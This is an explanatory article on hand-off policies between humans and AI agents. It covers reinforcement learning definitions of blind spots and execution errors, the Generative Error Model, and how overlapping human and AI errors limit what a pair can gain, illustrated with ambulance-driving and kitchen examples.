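# When control should pass between a human and an AI agent that have different blind spots

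## The hand-off problem

A human and an AI agent often share a task in which only one of them can act at a time. For example, a driver and a car's self-driving software share a steering wheel, and an operator and a remote robot share the robot's motors. A person or program must then decide who acts at each moment. Since the 1990s, researchers in robotics and machine learning have studied when these transfers of control, called hand-offs, should happen. The timing matters most when the human and the agent make mistakes in different situations, because a well-timed hand-off can then avoid the mistakes of both.

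*Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) uses a driving example to explain the problem. Developers train a driving agent in a simulator that contains cars and trucks but no ambulances. The agent practises at length and some of its sensors are more accurate than human perception, so it learns to drive much better in the simulator than a person could. Its sensors may well register the features that distinguish an ambulance, but those features never mattered in the simulator, so the agent learned to ignore them. On a real road, which has ambulances as well as cars and trucks, it treats an ambulance like any other vehicle. The human in the example recognises an ambulance and plans around it, but she is uneasy on a highway among large trucks and vans, so she drives mainly on roads without them.

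The example has three worlds: the simulator, the real world, and what the paper calls the "demo world", a restricted part of the real world where the human is comfortable and the researchers record how she drives. Neither partner has been fully trained or tested in the real world. Formally, the "human" is any helper whose reasoning the agent cannot inspect, and in the paper's experiments it was a second trained program.

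### States, actions and values

Most of the work on hand-offs uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. A *state* describes the situation at one moment. In the driving test that Ramakrishnan and colleagues built, the agent drives on a three-lane highway and the state is a list of 106 yes-or-no features: 5 for the agent's lane, 27 each for the nearest cars, trucks and ambulances, and 20 for trees, which are irrelevant to driving. An *action* is a move that whoever is in control can make, which in this test is going left, going right or staying in lane. After each action, the designers score the result with a number called a *reward*. A collision might get a large negative reward and a stretch of smooth progress a small positive one.

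A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. *Reward Machines* (2020) defines it generally as a probability for each action in each state; a simpler policy assigns one action to each state. The policy in the driving example takes features as input. If it ignores the ambulance features, a road with an ambulance behind the car and the same road with a delivery van behind it are the same input, so the policy has to return the same action for both.

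These parts fit together in a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of decisions made one after another under uncertainty. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so a state has to contain whatever matters for what comes next. Ramakrishnan and colleagues write the real world as $\{S,A,T,R\}$ and the simulator as $\{S_a,A,T,R\}$, where the only difference is that $S_a$ is a subset of $S$. They therefore assume that the simulator has the physics and rewards right and only leaves out some situations, which is too generous an assumption for many real simulators.

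The immediate reward is a poor guide to action, since a move that pays now may cost a great deal a second later. The *Q-value* of an action corrects for this. It is the total future reward that one can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the action itself, $r_1$ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number above 0 and at most 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Whoever knows the Q-values of the best possible policy can act perfectly by taking the highest-valued action in every state.

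Suppose an ambulance approaches the car from behind on a real road, and take these invented rewards. Staying in lane earns 1 now, for keeping up speed, and −20 a moment later, when the ambulance has to brake. Moving right earns 0 now and 1 afterwards. With just these two steps and no discounting, the Q-value of staying is 1 − 20 = −19 and that of moving over is 0 + 1 = 1, so the car should move over. But the agent learned its values in the simulator, where a vehicle approaching from behind requires no particular response. There, staying is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and moving over is worth 0 + 1 = 1, so the agent stays in lane. It applies its policy correctly but scores 20 points less than it would have by moving over.

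### Hand-off and hand-off policy

A *hand-off*, or transfer of control, occurs when the right to choose the next action passes from the human to the agent, or back. A *hand-off policy* is a rule for choosing whether the human or the agent acts in each situation. It is a policy in the sense just given, but it selects the human or the agent, who then picks left, right or stay. Ramakrishnan and colleagues predict how likely each party is to have a blind spot in each state, and let the agent act unless it is more likely than the human to have one.

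For the car, an obvious hand-off policy gives the human control when an ambulance is near and the agent control when a truck is near. This works as long as the two do not appear together. An ambulance driving between trucks is a bad situation for both drivers, and a hand-off policy cannot produce a good third action because it can only choose between their two.

A hand-off differs from advice, because an adviser never takes control. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026), an AI recommends and a human always makes the final decision. The paper contrasts this with research on "learning to defer", where the AI can make the final decision itself. Advice takes effect only if a person accepts it, whereas an agent in control can act without that acceptance. In the paper's model, a person follows her own judgement when she feels confident. When she feels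 unsure, she follows the AI with a probability that depends on how often it agreed with her in the confident cases. If it contradicted her in 30 per cent of those cases, she takes its advice in only 70 per cent of the unsure ones, even if its advice there is excellent. An adviser may therefore gain influence by agreeing with people when they are confident.

*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) defines a delegate as an AI agent that takes an action without the human checking its choice. Sometimes people have to delegate because there is no time to confer with the machine before each move, and sometimes they just want to save effort, as with agents that shop or schedule meetings. The line between delegation and advice is less clear in office work than in highway driving. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes AI roles that range from giving advice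 to carrying out tasks with little human involvement. It also cites earlier findings that AI suggestions can influence what people write and the opinions they express even when they keep final approval, so a person can have formal control but exercise rather little of it.

In blended control, by contrast, both parties act at once and a formula merges their commands. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the common version, a weighted sum:

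$$u_{\text{final}}=(1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{human}}+\alpha\,u_{\text{AI}}$$

At $\alpha=0$ the human has full control, at $\alpha=1$ the machine does, and values in between blend their commands. Blending suits a robotic arm that steadies a patient's shaky reach, where both commands point roughly the same way, but it is much less suited to a pair with different blind spots. If a human steers left around an obstacle and the agent steers right, an even blend drives straight into it. When only one party is right, any blend weakens the correct action. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) treats switching as the special case in which $\alpha$ jumps between 0 and 1, and reserves the name "traded control" for switching in which the robot takes over a whole sub-task. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) point out that the blending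 methods they review need human input at every time step, which tires the operator, while switching lets the human leave the machine alone until something requires her attention. Their own framework allows exactly one party in control at any time, which is what "hand-off" means from here on.

Robotics also has a large literature on physical handovers, such as a robot passing someone a cup. *Object Handovers* (2020) defines the physical exchange as lasting from the receiver's first touch to the giver's complete release, so both parties briefly hold the object. Policy writers have recently begun using "handoff" for a much larger change. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) use it for AI companies giving their research and development over to AI agents, which is a separate subject.

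### What a hand-off policy has to settle

A good hand-off policy has to account for who is likely to err in the current situation, how much harm the error would do, and how much the transfer itself would disrupt the work. It also has to give the decision to someone who is in a position to make it.

Suppose that in some state the agent errs with probability 0.05 and the human with probability 0.20. The agent's error is a failure to yield, with a loss of 20, and the human's is a hesitant lane change, with a loss of 1. The expected loss is then 0.05 × 20 = 1 with the agent in control and 0.20 × 1 = 0.2 with the human, so the human should drive. The simple rule in the 2019 paper would pick the agent because it compares only the probabilities. If the agent is already driving, switching to the human is worthwhile only if the switch itself adds a loss of less than 0.8.

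Banik and Hovakimyan assign a penalty to each party's part in a takeover, to represent mental load, the effort of switching attention and the risk of the transition itself. With this penalty, the right choice depends on who already has control. On two identical stretches of road, it can be best to leave the human driving on one and the agent driving on the other, because each was already driving. A hand-off policy that takes only the traffic as its input cannot make this distinction.

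The proposals differ considerably on who decides when control should pass. In Greenwood and colleagues' model, the human decides by comparing how well she expects to do herself with how well she expects the machine to do across all the situations that look the same to her as the present one. Ramakrishnan and colleagues leave the decision to models trained to predict both parties' failures. Banik and Hovakimyan let either party ask for a transfer but rank the human higher. She can take control without the machine's consent, although in their model her attempt may fail, whereas the machine gets control from her only if both agree.

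In all of these arrangements, a party may have to judge a situation it does not fully see. Greenwood and colleagues mention a driver who does not know about a hidden driveway ahead that tends to cause accidents. She may keep control when the car would have driven better, and she cannot tell this from what she sees. The agent in the ambulance example has the same problem in deciding when to ask for help. Handing the decision to a separate predictor removes the conflict of roles, but the predictor still depends on the features and data it has.

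### From adjustable autonomy to learned agents

Researchers first posed much of this problem under the name "adjustable autonomy", meaning that an agent varies its own independence, passing decisions to a human or taking them back as the situation requires. In 2002 Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, called whether and when to transfer control "arguably the fundamental research problem" of the field. They saw a conflict between getting the best decision, which often means asking the human, and interrupting the human as little as possible. They also listed several existing rules for when to transfer control. George Ferguson, James Allen and Bradford Miller (1996) had the agent hand over a decision when it lacked the ability to make it, and Gregory Dorais and colleagues (1998) when a wrong decision could do serious harm. One 1999 rule considered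 only uncertainty. Another 1999 rule, by Eric Horvitz and two colleagues, compared the expected benefit of transferring the decision with that of deciding autonomously. Horvitz later co-wrote the 2019 paper on blind spots.

Agents built on large language models raise the same choices again. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) describe a personal assistant that may be free to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting. It has to decide when to act, ask, wait or transfer control, which they call established problems of adjustable autonomy. They also warn that handing a decision to a person achieves nothing if she lacks the context, time or expertise to make it, and this applies equally to the car.

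Learning adds a source of error that the agent's own uncertainty may not reveal. The rule of handing over control whenever the agent's uncertainty is high works if the agent is uncertain where it is likely to be wrong. An agent that has learned to ignore ambulances may not be uncertain when one is behind it. In the road example above, its values were 2 for staying in lane and 1 for moving over, the same as they would have been with a delivery van behind it. A rule that used only those values would have left the agent in control.

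## Blind spots and execution errors

A *blind spot* is a set of situations in which an actor errs systematically because it does not see, or has learned to ignore, a feature that matters. An agent has one if it stays in front of an ambulance because it treats the ambulance like a van. An *execution error* is a slip that an actor makes despite understanding the situation correctly, through noise, slowness, carelessness or lack of practice. A driver makes one if she recognises the ambulance but moves over too late. The ambulance has to brake in both cases, but a hand-off policy can use a blind spot to decide where to take control away from an actor, whereas random slips make the actor less reliable in every situation.

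### Two definitions of a blind spot

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that lacks a feature altogether. Several states of the real world, such as a road with an ambulance behind the car and one with a van, then correspond to a single state as the agent represents it, which the paper calls a simulator state. A simulator state is a blind spot, written $B(s_{sim})=1$, if

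$$\exists\, s_{real}\ \text{mapping to}\ s_{sim}\ \text{such that}\ A(s_{real},\pi_{sim}(s_{sim}))=1$$

Here $\pi_{sim}$ is the policy the agent learned in simulation, and $A$ returns 1 if an action is unacceptable in a real state and 0 if it is acceptable. So the agent has a blind spot wherever its action is unacceptable in at least one of the real states that look the same to it.

The 2019 paper on joint execution starts from a different agent, whose sensors can register the feature but which learned to ignore it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues define this agent's blind spots over real states. A state $s$ belongs to one if

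$$Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*(\phi(s)))-Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi_a(\phi(s)))>\varepsilon$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the list of features of the state, $\pi^*$ is the best policy in the real world and $\pi_a$ is the agent's policy. The left-hand side is the future reward that the agent's choice throws away, assuming perfect action from the next step on. If the loss exceeds the threshold $\varepsilon$, the state is in the agent's blind spot. Putting the human's policy $\pi_h$ in place of $\pi_a$ defines the human's blind spots in the same way. The 2018 paper had no need for this second half because it assumed a human helper who always knew the best action.

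The invented road example from the previous section shows how the definitions differ. An agent that stays in lane loses 20 if the vehicle behind it is an ambulance and nothing if it is a van. If a loss above 5 is unacceptable, only the ambulance road is a blind spot under the 2019 definition. Under the 2018 definition, both roads are the same simulator state, "vehicle close behind", and the ambulance makes that whole state a blind spot. This doesn't depend on how rare the bad case is, so if one vehicle in a thousand is an ambulance, an agent that hands over in every blind spot will hand over about a thousand times to avoid one error.

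A single unacceptable action proves that a simulator state is a blind spot, but no number of acceptable actions can prove that the state is safe, because the next vehicle may be an ambulance that the agent cannot distinguish from other vehicles. More practice in the simulator does not help either. The 2018 method therefore uses features the agent has, such as a vehicle's size or colour, and learns from human feedback which of them are associated with errors.

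Both papers used versions of a game called Catcher, in which the agent moves a paddle under falling fruit. In the 2018 version, the real task includes bad fruit that the agent should move away from, but the agent's state contains nothing that distinguishes it from good fruit. In the 2019 version, the agent can register the fruit's colour and size. Its simulator contains red and blue fruit of one size, so it learns to ignore size and then errs on large blue fruit. The human practises only with blue fruit of both sizes and errs on small red fruit. Because size is available, a separate program can learn to use it and take control from the agent only when the fruit is large and blue.

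The narrower definition is more useful when such a feature exists. If a hand-off program shares the agent's sensors and finds nothing in their data that correlates with ambulances, it faces the same problem as in the 2018 paper. There are also intermediate cases. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that if a noisy feature identifies 30 per cent of ambulances, the program can learn to hand over for those.

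The 2019 inequality measures only how bad an action is, so a single late reaction by a competent driver can satisfy it. The paper's text excludes such accidents by describing blind spots as regions of systematic error. The paper also assumes that missing features cause all of the agent's real-world errors. Under this assumption, the agent has blind spots but makes no execution errors.

Ramakrishnan's (2019) doctoral thesis at MIT brought these strands together. One part covers agents that cannot observe some feature of the world. Another covers agents and humans who perceive a great deal but attend to only some of it, and who can transfer control to each other. Another part is about determining whether a human's error came from a flawed view of the world or from something else, such as noise or insufficient training.

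### Why slips call for a different hand-off rule

Suppose a car has to make 100 decisions on a real road, and an ambulance is close behind in 5 of them. The agent errs only in those 5, while the human errs at random in 20 per cent of all decisions. Alone, the agent would make 5 errors and the human 20 on average, so if we chose the driver by overall error rate, the agent would drive the whole way. But if the human takes over for the 5 decisions with an ambulance close behind, she makes 1 error on average and the agent makes none.

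If the agent's 5 errors are instead slips scattered at random over the 100 decisions, the human is more likely than the agent to err on any given decision, and no hand-off to her helps. The agent's error rate is 5 per cent either way, so whoever designs a hand-off policy has to know how the errors are distributed.

The human's execution errors matter even where neither she nor the agent has a blind spot. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe a human who deviates at random in 20 per cent of her demonstrations in a region where the agent is perfect. A program that models only blind spots finds none there and gives each an equal chance of control, even though the agent is more reliable. The researchers' method avoids this by treating the human's unexplained deviations as evidence against giving her control.

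All this treats the slip rate as constant, which may be wrong for language models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the knowledge and plan for a long task, so the models only had to execute it. The models became more likely to make mistakes once their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models still showed this effect, although letting models reason before answering reduced it. For an agent like this, a recent slip is a reason to take control away now, even in a situation it normally handles well.

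### The Generative Error Model

An observer who sees one driver block one ambulance usually cannot tell which kind of error it was. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021) proposed the Generative Error Model (GEM) in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* to infer the kind of error from many recorded decisions. The model describes how hidden causes produce actions, and the observer uses it to infer the causes from the actions. The observer knows the true state of the world and the best action in each state, and has a record of what the actor did in each state and whether it was an error.

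The model assumes that each decision comes about in five steps:

1. The true state is a list of features $f_1,\dots,f_k$. A *mask* $b$, a list of zeros and ones of the same length, describes the actor's blind spot. If $b_j=1$, the actor cannot observe feature $f_j$. The mask is the same for all of the actor's decisions.
2. The mask removes the hidden features, which leaves the actor's observation $o$.
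3. The actor fills in the gaps with an assumption, which gives an implicit state $s$. For example, a driver who cannot identify ambulances may assume that the vehicle behind her is a van.
4. With probability $1-\eta$ the actor takes the best action for the implicit state, and with probability $\eta$ a random one. This $\eta$ is the execution noise. The paper lets it range from 1 per cent, for an expert, to 40 per cent, for a beginner.
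5. The observer judges the action against the true state. The best action for a van may be an error when the vehicle is an ambulance.

To infer the hidden causes, the observer applies Bayes' rule to every combination of mask and noise level:

$$P(b,\eta\mid D)\ \propto\ P(b)\,P(\eta)\prod_i\sum_{o^i}P(o^i\mid s^i_{real},b)\sum_{s^i}P(s^i\mid o^i)\,\pi^*(a^i\mid s^i,\eta)$$

The product runs over the recorded decisions $D$, and each factor is the probability that an actor with this mask and noise would have made that decision. $P(b)$ and $P(\eta)$ are the observer's beliefs before seeing any data. In small problems, a computer can work through every combination. In larger ones, the 2021 paper uses Gibbs sampling, which alternates between drawing a plausible mask for the current noise level and a plausible noise level for the current mask.

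An invented example shows why this can work. A driver makes 20 decisions with a vehicle close behind, and she stays in lane every time. Staying is right for the 16 vans and wrong for the four ambulances. One explanation is that she mistakes ambulances for vans and has a noise level of 3 per cent, meaning that she picks one of three possible moves at random 3 per cent of the time. A random pick matches her intended move a third of the time, so each of her actions had probability 0.97 + 0.01 = 0.98, and the whole record has probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. The other explanation is that she has no blind spot and a noise level of 30 per cent. Each correct action then had probability 0.8 and each wrong one 0.1, so the record has probability 0.8¹⁶ × 0.1⁴, or about 0.000003. Her record is therefore more than 200,000 times as probable under the blind-spot explanation. If she had met only one ambulance,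 that decision would favour the blind spot by only about ten to one, which a strong prior belief that blind spots are rare could cancel.

In the first experiment, a simulated agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones on a 10 by 10 grid, but it could not see colour and assumed that every object was green. It also acted at random 10 per cent of the time. After 100 recorded decisions, GEM assigned a probability of 70 per cent to the correct mask, in which only colour is hidden. It estimated the noise much less accurately, with 40 per cent as the most likely level when the true level was 10 per cent. Ramakrishnan and colleagues explain that high noise can account for almost any action, and they recommend better prior information about it.

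The second experiment used real people in a mock kitchen. Each participant studied a menu of three dishes for two minutes and then prepared 25 dishes from memory, with a one-minute refresher after every five. The kitchen had 14 ingredients, and the researchers made the salt and sugar indistinguishable. They recorded 2,420 decisions, though the paper does not state how many people took part. About 24 per cent were errors. The researchers attributed 7.23 percentage points to confusing salt with sugar and 16.78 to other causes, such as forgetting an ingredient.

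GEM had to identify exactly which ingredient locations each participant didn't know, given that there were at most three. It identified the full set correctly about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for random guessing. It also correctly inferred that people were most likely to assume the salt's location held sugar. This is good evidence that GEM can find a blind spot in noisy human behaviour. But it was still wrong for most participants, even though the kitchen's designers had planted the blind spot and knew the correct action at every step, which is more than an observer on a real road would usually know.

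A blind spot need not produce an error every time. In the kitchen example, a participant who cannot tell the salt jar from the sugar jar and guesses will sometimes pick the right one. Her errors then look random from one dish to the next, but they all involve salt and sugar, which reveals the blind spot.

GEM puts every other cause of error into a single noise term. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) divides these causes further. In its model, a person may confuse her goal, as when she spells "pear" as "paer", or plan too few steps ahead, as when she uses up a key that she will need later. The paper uses "execution error" more narrowly, for an action she did not plan, such as dropping a block. In one experiment, 18 people watched an agent move through a maze with locked doors and judged its goal. The judgements of a model with both planning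 and action mistakes had a correlation of 0.87 with theirs. This shows how observers interpret mistakes and does not measure how often people make each kind. Still, the distinction is useful for hand-offs, because poor planning is predictable. A person who thinks two steps ahead will tend to fail where the task requires four, and a hand-off policy could give the agent control there. A policy that treats her failures as noise will underestimate her in easy mazes as well.

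### Hard cases

A driver who has never come across an ambulance can still see its flashing lights, so it does not look like a van to her, and the 2018 definition, taken literally, does not apply. If she stays in lane because she does not know what the lights mean, the 2019 definition does apply, since it considers only how bad the action is. GEM would probably classify her as unable to observe the lights, because she acts exactly like someone who cannot. An engineer who relied on that result might install a warning sensor when the driver only needed to be told what the lights mean. If she instead moves over for every fast vehicle behind her, she has no blind spot under either definition, even if she knows nothing about ambulances.

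*PROMPT* (2026), a study of prompts for clinical AI, includes a case that helps distinguish failures to see from failures to interpret. An AI model had to say which way the letters on an eye chart pointed. When its prompt included a rule for decoding them, 120 of its 122 errors were on the smallest line and the other 2 were among the 9,360 letters on the larger lines, which suggests a limit of resolution. Without the rule, the model answered "right", the direction a normal E points, in 63 per cent of its errors. It could evidently make out most of the letters, so these errors look like the kind of default assumption that GEM represents by the implicit state. They were systematic, but a sharper image would probably not have prevented them.

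A tired driver who sees the ambulance but reacts late makes an execution error. These errors may cluster on night drives, so a hand-off policy should then favor the agent at night, even though she has no blind spot there. GEM's single noise level would average her daytime and nighttime performance. Severe tiredness can also stop her from noticing the ambulance at all. This gives her a temporary blind spot, which GEM can't represent because its mask never changes.

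Neither definition depends on confidence, so an agent can be confidently wrong in a blind spot, and often is. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) distinguishes a model's low-confidence errors, called known unknowns, from its high-confidence errors, called unknown unknowns. Its example is an image classifier that confidently labels a white dog as a cat because its training data were unrepresentative. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticises the common practice of testing language models only on whether their answers are correct, which treats confident and hesitant errors alike. Only hesitant errors would trigger a rule that hands over control when the agent is uncertain.

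The last case is a systematic but minor error. Suppose an agent always follows ambulances at too great a distance and loses 0.5 of reward at each step. Whether this is a blind spot depends on the threshold the designers choose. In the 2018 paper, a strict judge accepted only the best action. A lenient one ranked all possible mistakes by severity and accepted the least severe 95 per cent in Catcher, or 70 per cent in a version of the game FlappyBird. The same agent can therefore have far more blind spots under the strict judge than under the lenient one.

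A threshold on single actions can also miss a loss that accumulates. The 2019 inequality assumes the agent acts perfectly after the current step, so it counts a loss of only 0.5 at each step. With $\varepsilon=1$, none of these steps is in a blind spot. But over 100 steps the agent loses 50, more than twice the loss from blocking the ambulance once in the invented example.

### Mistaking one kind of error for the other

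An observer who mistakes slips for blind spots will find blind spots that do not exist. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this by fixing GEM's noise at 1 per cent, which left it almost no way to explain an odd action except as a blind spot. On the grid, with an agent that acted at random 30 per cent of the time, this version attributed the random actions to additional hidden features. It also did very poorly in the kitchen, where a version fixed at 20 per cent, close to the true level, did about as well as the full model. The noise term is therefore worth having even though GEM estimates it badly. When a human and an agent share the driving, a false blind spot can be dangerous. If a few of the human's slips happen to occur near ambulances, the policy may treat ambulances as her blind spot and give control to an agent that has that blind spot itself.

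The opposite mistake is to treat a blind spot as bad luck. An agent that blocks every ambulance but meets few of them has an excellent overall record, so a policy that makes this mistake will leave it in control when the next ambulance comes. The usual remedies for bad luck, such as averaging repeated attempts, don't fix a blind spot either. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divide a language model's errors into bias, the tendency to give a particular wrong answer, and variance, the inconsistency between attempts at the same question. When they averaged up to 32 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini on difficult science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and bias stayed the same. They also note that averaging is impractical for actions in the world, because an agent usually cannot go back and try again. Bias corresponds only roughly to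 a blind spot, since a model can be consistently wrong for reasons other than a missing feature.

Blind spots and execution errors also need different repairs. A systematic error has one cause, so one repair can remove many failures, according to *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building language software. Random errors have no common cause, and adding a special rule for each tends to create new errors elsewhere. In the kitchen, a label on the salt jar would fix the blind spot, while forgotten ingredients call for practice or reminders. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction for language models, between not having the correct answer and giving a wrong one despite having it. They found that telling the two apart helped reduce false answers.

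Measuring the mix of errors can mislead too. Hägele and colleagues reported that variance made up a larger share of the errors when models reasoned for longer, and in several settings when the models were larger. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object that this share is a poor measure of how often a model slips. A model that answers every question correctly eight times out of nine gets the maximum inconsistency score of 1.0, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 0.125. They instead counted how often a model fails a question that it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of a general-knowledge test, this lapse rate was lower for the largest model than for the smallest in all three families tested. A hand-off policy needs a measure of how often an agent slips, like the lapse rate. An agent whose few remaining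 errors are all slips may still be the best choice to have control, but a policy that judged it by the share alone would take control away from it.

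## How much a pair can gain from different errors

A human and an agent achieve *complementarity* if they do better together than either would alone. Beating the human alone is not enough, because the agent alone might do better than the pair. In the earlier example of 100 road decisions, the pair achieved complementarity by averaging 1 error, compared with 5 for the agent alone.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a human and an AI who exchange information may settle on an answer that neither proposed at first. With a hand-off, one of them answers alone, so the pair fails wherever both would have failed.

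### The overlap of errors sets the ceiling

Suppose the human and the agent each err in 10 per cent of situations, and a perfect hand-off policy gives control to whichever of them will act correctly, if either will. If their errors never overlap, the pair makes no errors. If their errors are independent, both err in 10 per cent of 10 per cent of situations, so the pair errs in 1 per cent. If they always err in the same situations, the pair still errs in 10 per cent, and hand-offs do not reduce errors.

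Researchers often report overlap as a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they coincide. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use an identity that turns this correlation into the share of situations in which both err:

$$P(\text{both err})=e_H e_A+\rho\sqrt{e_H(1-e_H)\,e_A(1-e_A)}$$

Here $e_H$ and $e_A$ are the error rates of the human and the agent. If both rates are 10 per cent, even a correlation of 0.3 between their errors means that both are wrong in 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7 per cent of cases, almost four times the 1 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

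A hand-off policy can approach this ceiling only if it can predict whether the human or the AI is about to make a mistake. This is possible when the mistakes come from blind spots, but not when they are random.

### What an imperfect hand-off leaves

Now suppose a detector predicts the agent's blind spots and hands control to the human whenever it raises an alarm. It catches 80 per cent of the blind spots and raises false alarms in 10 per cent of the situations that are safe for the agent. The two parties' blind spots do not overlap, and each covers 10 per cent of situations. Out of 1,000 situations:

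- The agent is blind in 100. The detector catches 80 of these, which the human handles correctly, and misses 20, in which the agent errs.
- The other 900 are safe for the agent, but the detector raises a false alarm in 90. The human is blind in 100 of the 900, so if the false alarms fall evenly, she is blind in 10 of the 90.

The pair errs in 30 situations, or 3 per cent. If the human also makes mistakes in 5 per cent of the other 160 situations she handles, that adds 8 errors and brings the total to 3.8 per cent. This is still well below 10 per cent, but a third of the 30 blind-spot errors come from handing control to the human when the agent would have acted correctly.

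The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let $h$ be the share of the agent's errors that the detector catches, $f$ its false-alarm rate and $o$ the overlap. If alarms are no more or less likely where the human errs, the pair improves on the agent alone by

$$h\,(e_A-o)-f\,(e_H-o)$$

The first term counts the agent's errors that the human puts right, and the second counts the errors she makes after false alarms. For two parties who each err in 10 per cent of situations, and leaving out additional slips, the results are:

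| Relation between the errors | Both err | Pair's errors, perfect hand-off | Pair's errors, this detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Independent | 1% | 1% | 3.7% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| Coincide | 10% | 10% | 10% |

False alarms do more harm when the human is less reliable than the agent. Suppose the human errs in 30 per cent of situations and the agent, independently, in 10 per cent, so that both err in 3 per cent. The detector then removes 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 percentage points of error, and its false alarms add 0.1 × 27 = 2.7. The pair errs in 7.1 per cent of situations, which is still better than the agent alone. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 25 per cent, false alarms add 6.75 points and the pair does worse than the agent alone, even though the human could have corrected 70 per cent of the agent's errors.

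### How far human and AI errors coincide

To measure overlap in errors, researchers have to test both parties separately on the same cases. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people and four AI models on detecting synthetic legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation in correctness was 0.26 to 0.34 between people and each model, and 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models. A person would therefore be a much better partner for an AI model than a second model of the same accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

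*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written medical cases. On average, a physician failed to list the correct diagnosis in 49 per cent of cases, and the best model failed in 34 per cent. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in about 30 per cent of the cases that this model missed, so both failed in roughly 24 per cent of all cases. If their errors had been independent, both would have failed in 17 per cent, which implies a correlation of about 0.3 between their errors. A perfect choice between the two would have cut the failure rate from the model's 34 per cent to 24 per cent. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and the cases were probably not typical of ordinary practice because the editors of the platform they came from may have favoured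 instructive ones.

An older experiment found the same ordering. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people and image classifiers to identify objects in distorted photographs. The researchers estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a human and a machine, about 0.7 between two humans and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. These correlations are between underlying confidence scores, so they cannot be used in the formula for joint errors.

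Sometimes a pair can gain nothing from handing off cases, because the human gets wrong every case that the AI gets wrong. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested intermediate physicians, senior physicians and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 cases. The model misdiagnosed four cases, and most physicians in each group, working without its help, got the same four wrong. If each group had decided by majority, even a perfect hand-off policy would have done no better than leaving every case to the model. However, 40 cases is a small sample, and individual physicians may have done better than their group.

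Joint errors are rare, so small samples generally make their rate hard to estimate. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that each hospital measure the overlap between clinician and model errors on its own cases before it adopts a language model. In their invented example, a clinician errs in 9.5 per cent of 1,000 cases, the model errs in 7.5 per cent and both err in 1.5 per cent, about twice the 0.71 per cent expected if their errors were independent. They suggest rejecting a model if joint errors exceed, say, 1.2 times the independent rate. But a pair with independent errors would pass that test in only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 per cent of audits with 20,000 cases.

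The test also seems too strict for deciding whether hand-offs are worthwhile. In the same example, a perfect hand-off would cut the model's error rate from 7.5 to 1.5 per cent, so a pair can gain a lot even when their errors overlap far more than independence predicts.

### Why blind spots come to be shared

One reason is that some situations are hard for everyone. Suppose half of all driving takes place in clear weather, where neither party errs, and half in fog, where each independently errs 20 per cent of the time. Each then errs in 10 per cent of situations overall, but both err in 2 per cent, twice the 1 per cent expected if their errors were independent across all driving. Amoei and colleagues mention a classic software engineering study in which Knight and Leveson (1986) ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together much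 more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Amoei and colleagues also cite evidence that breast-scan lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are hard for AI too.

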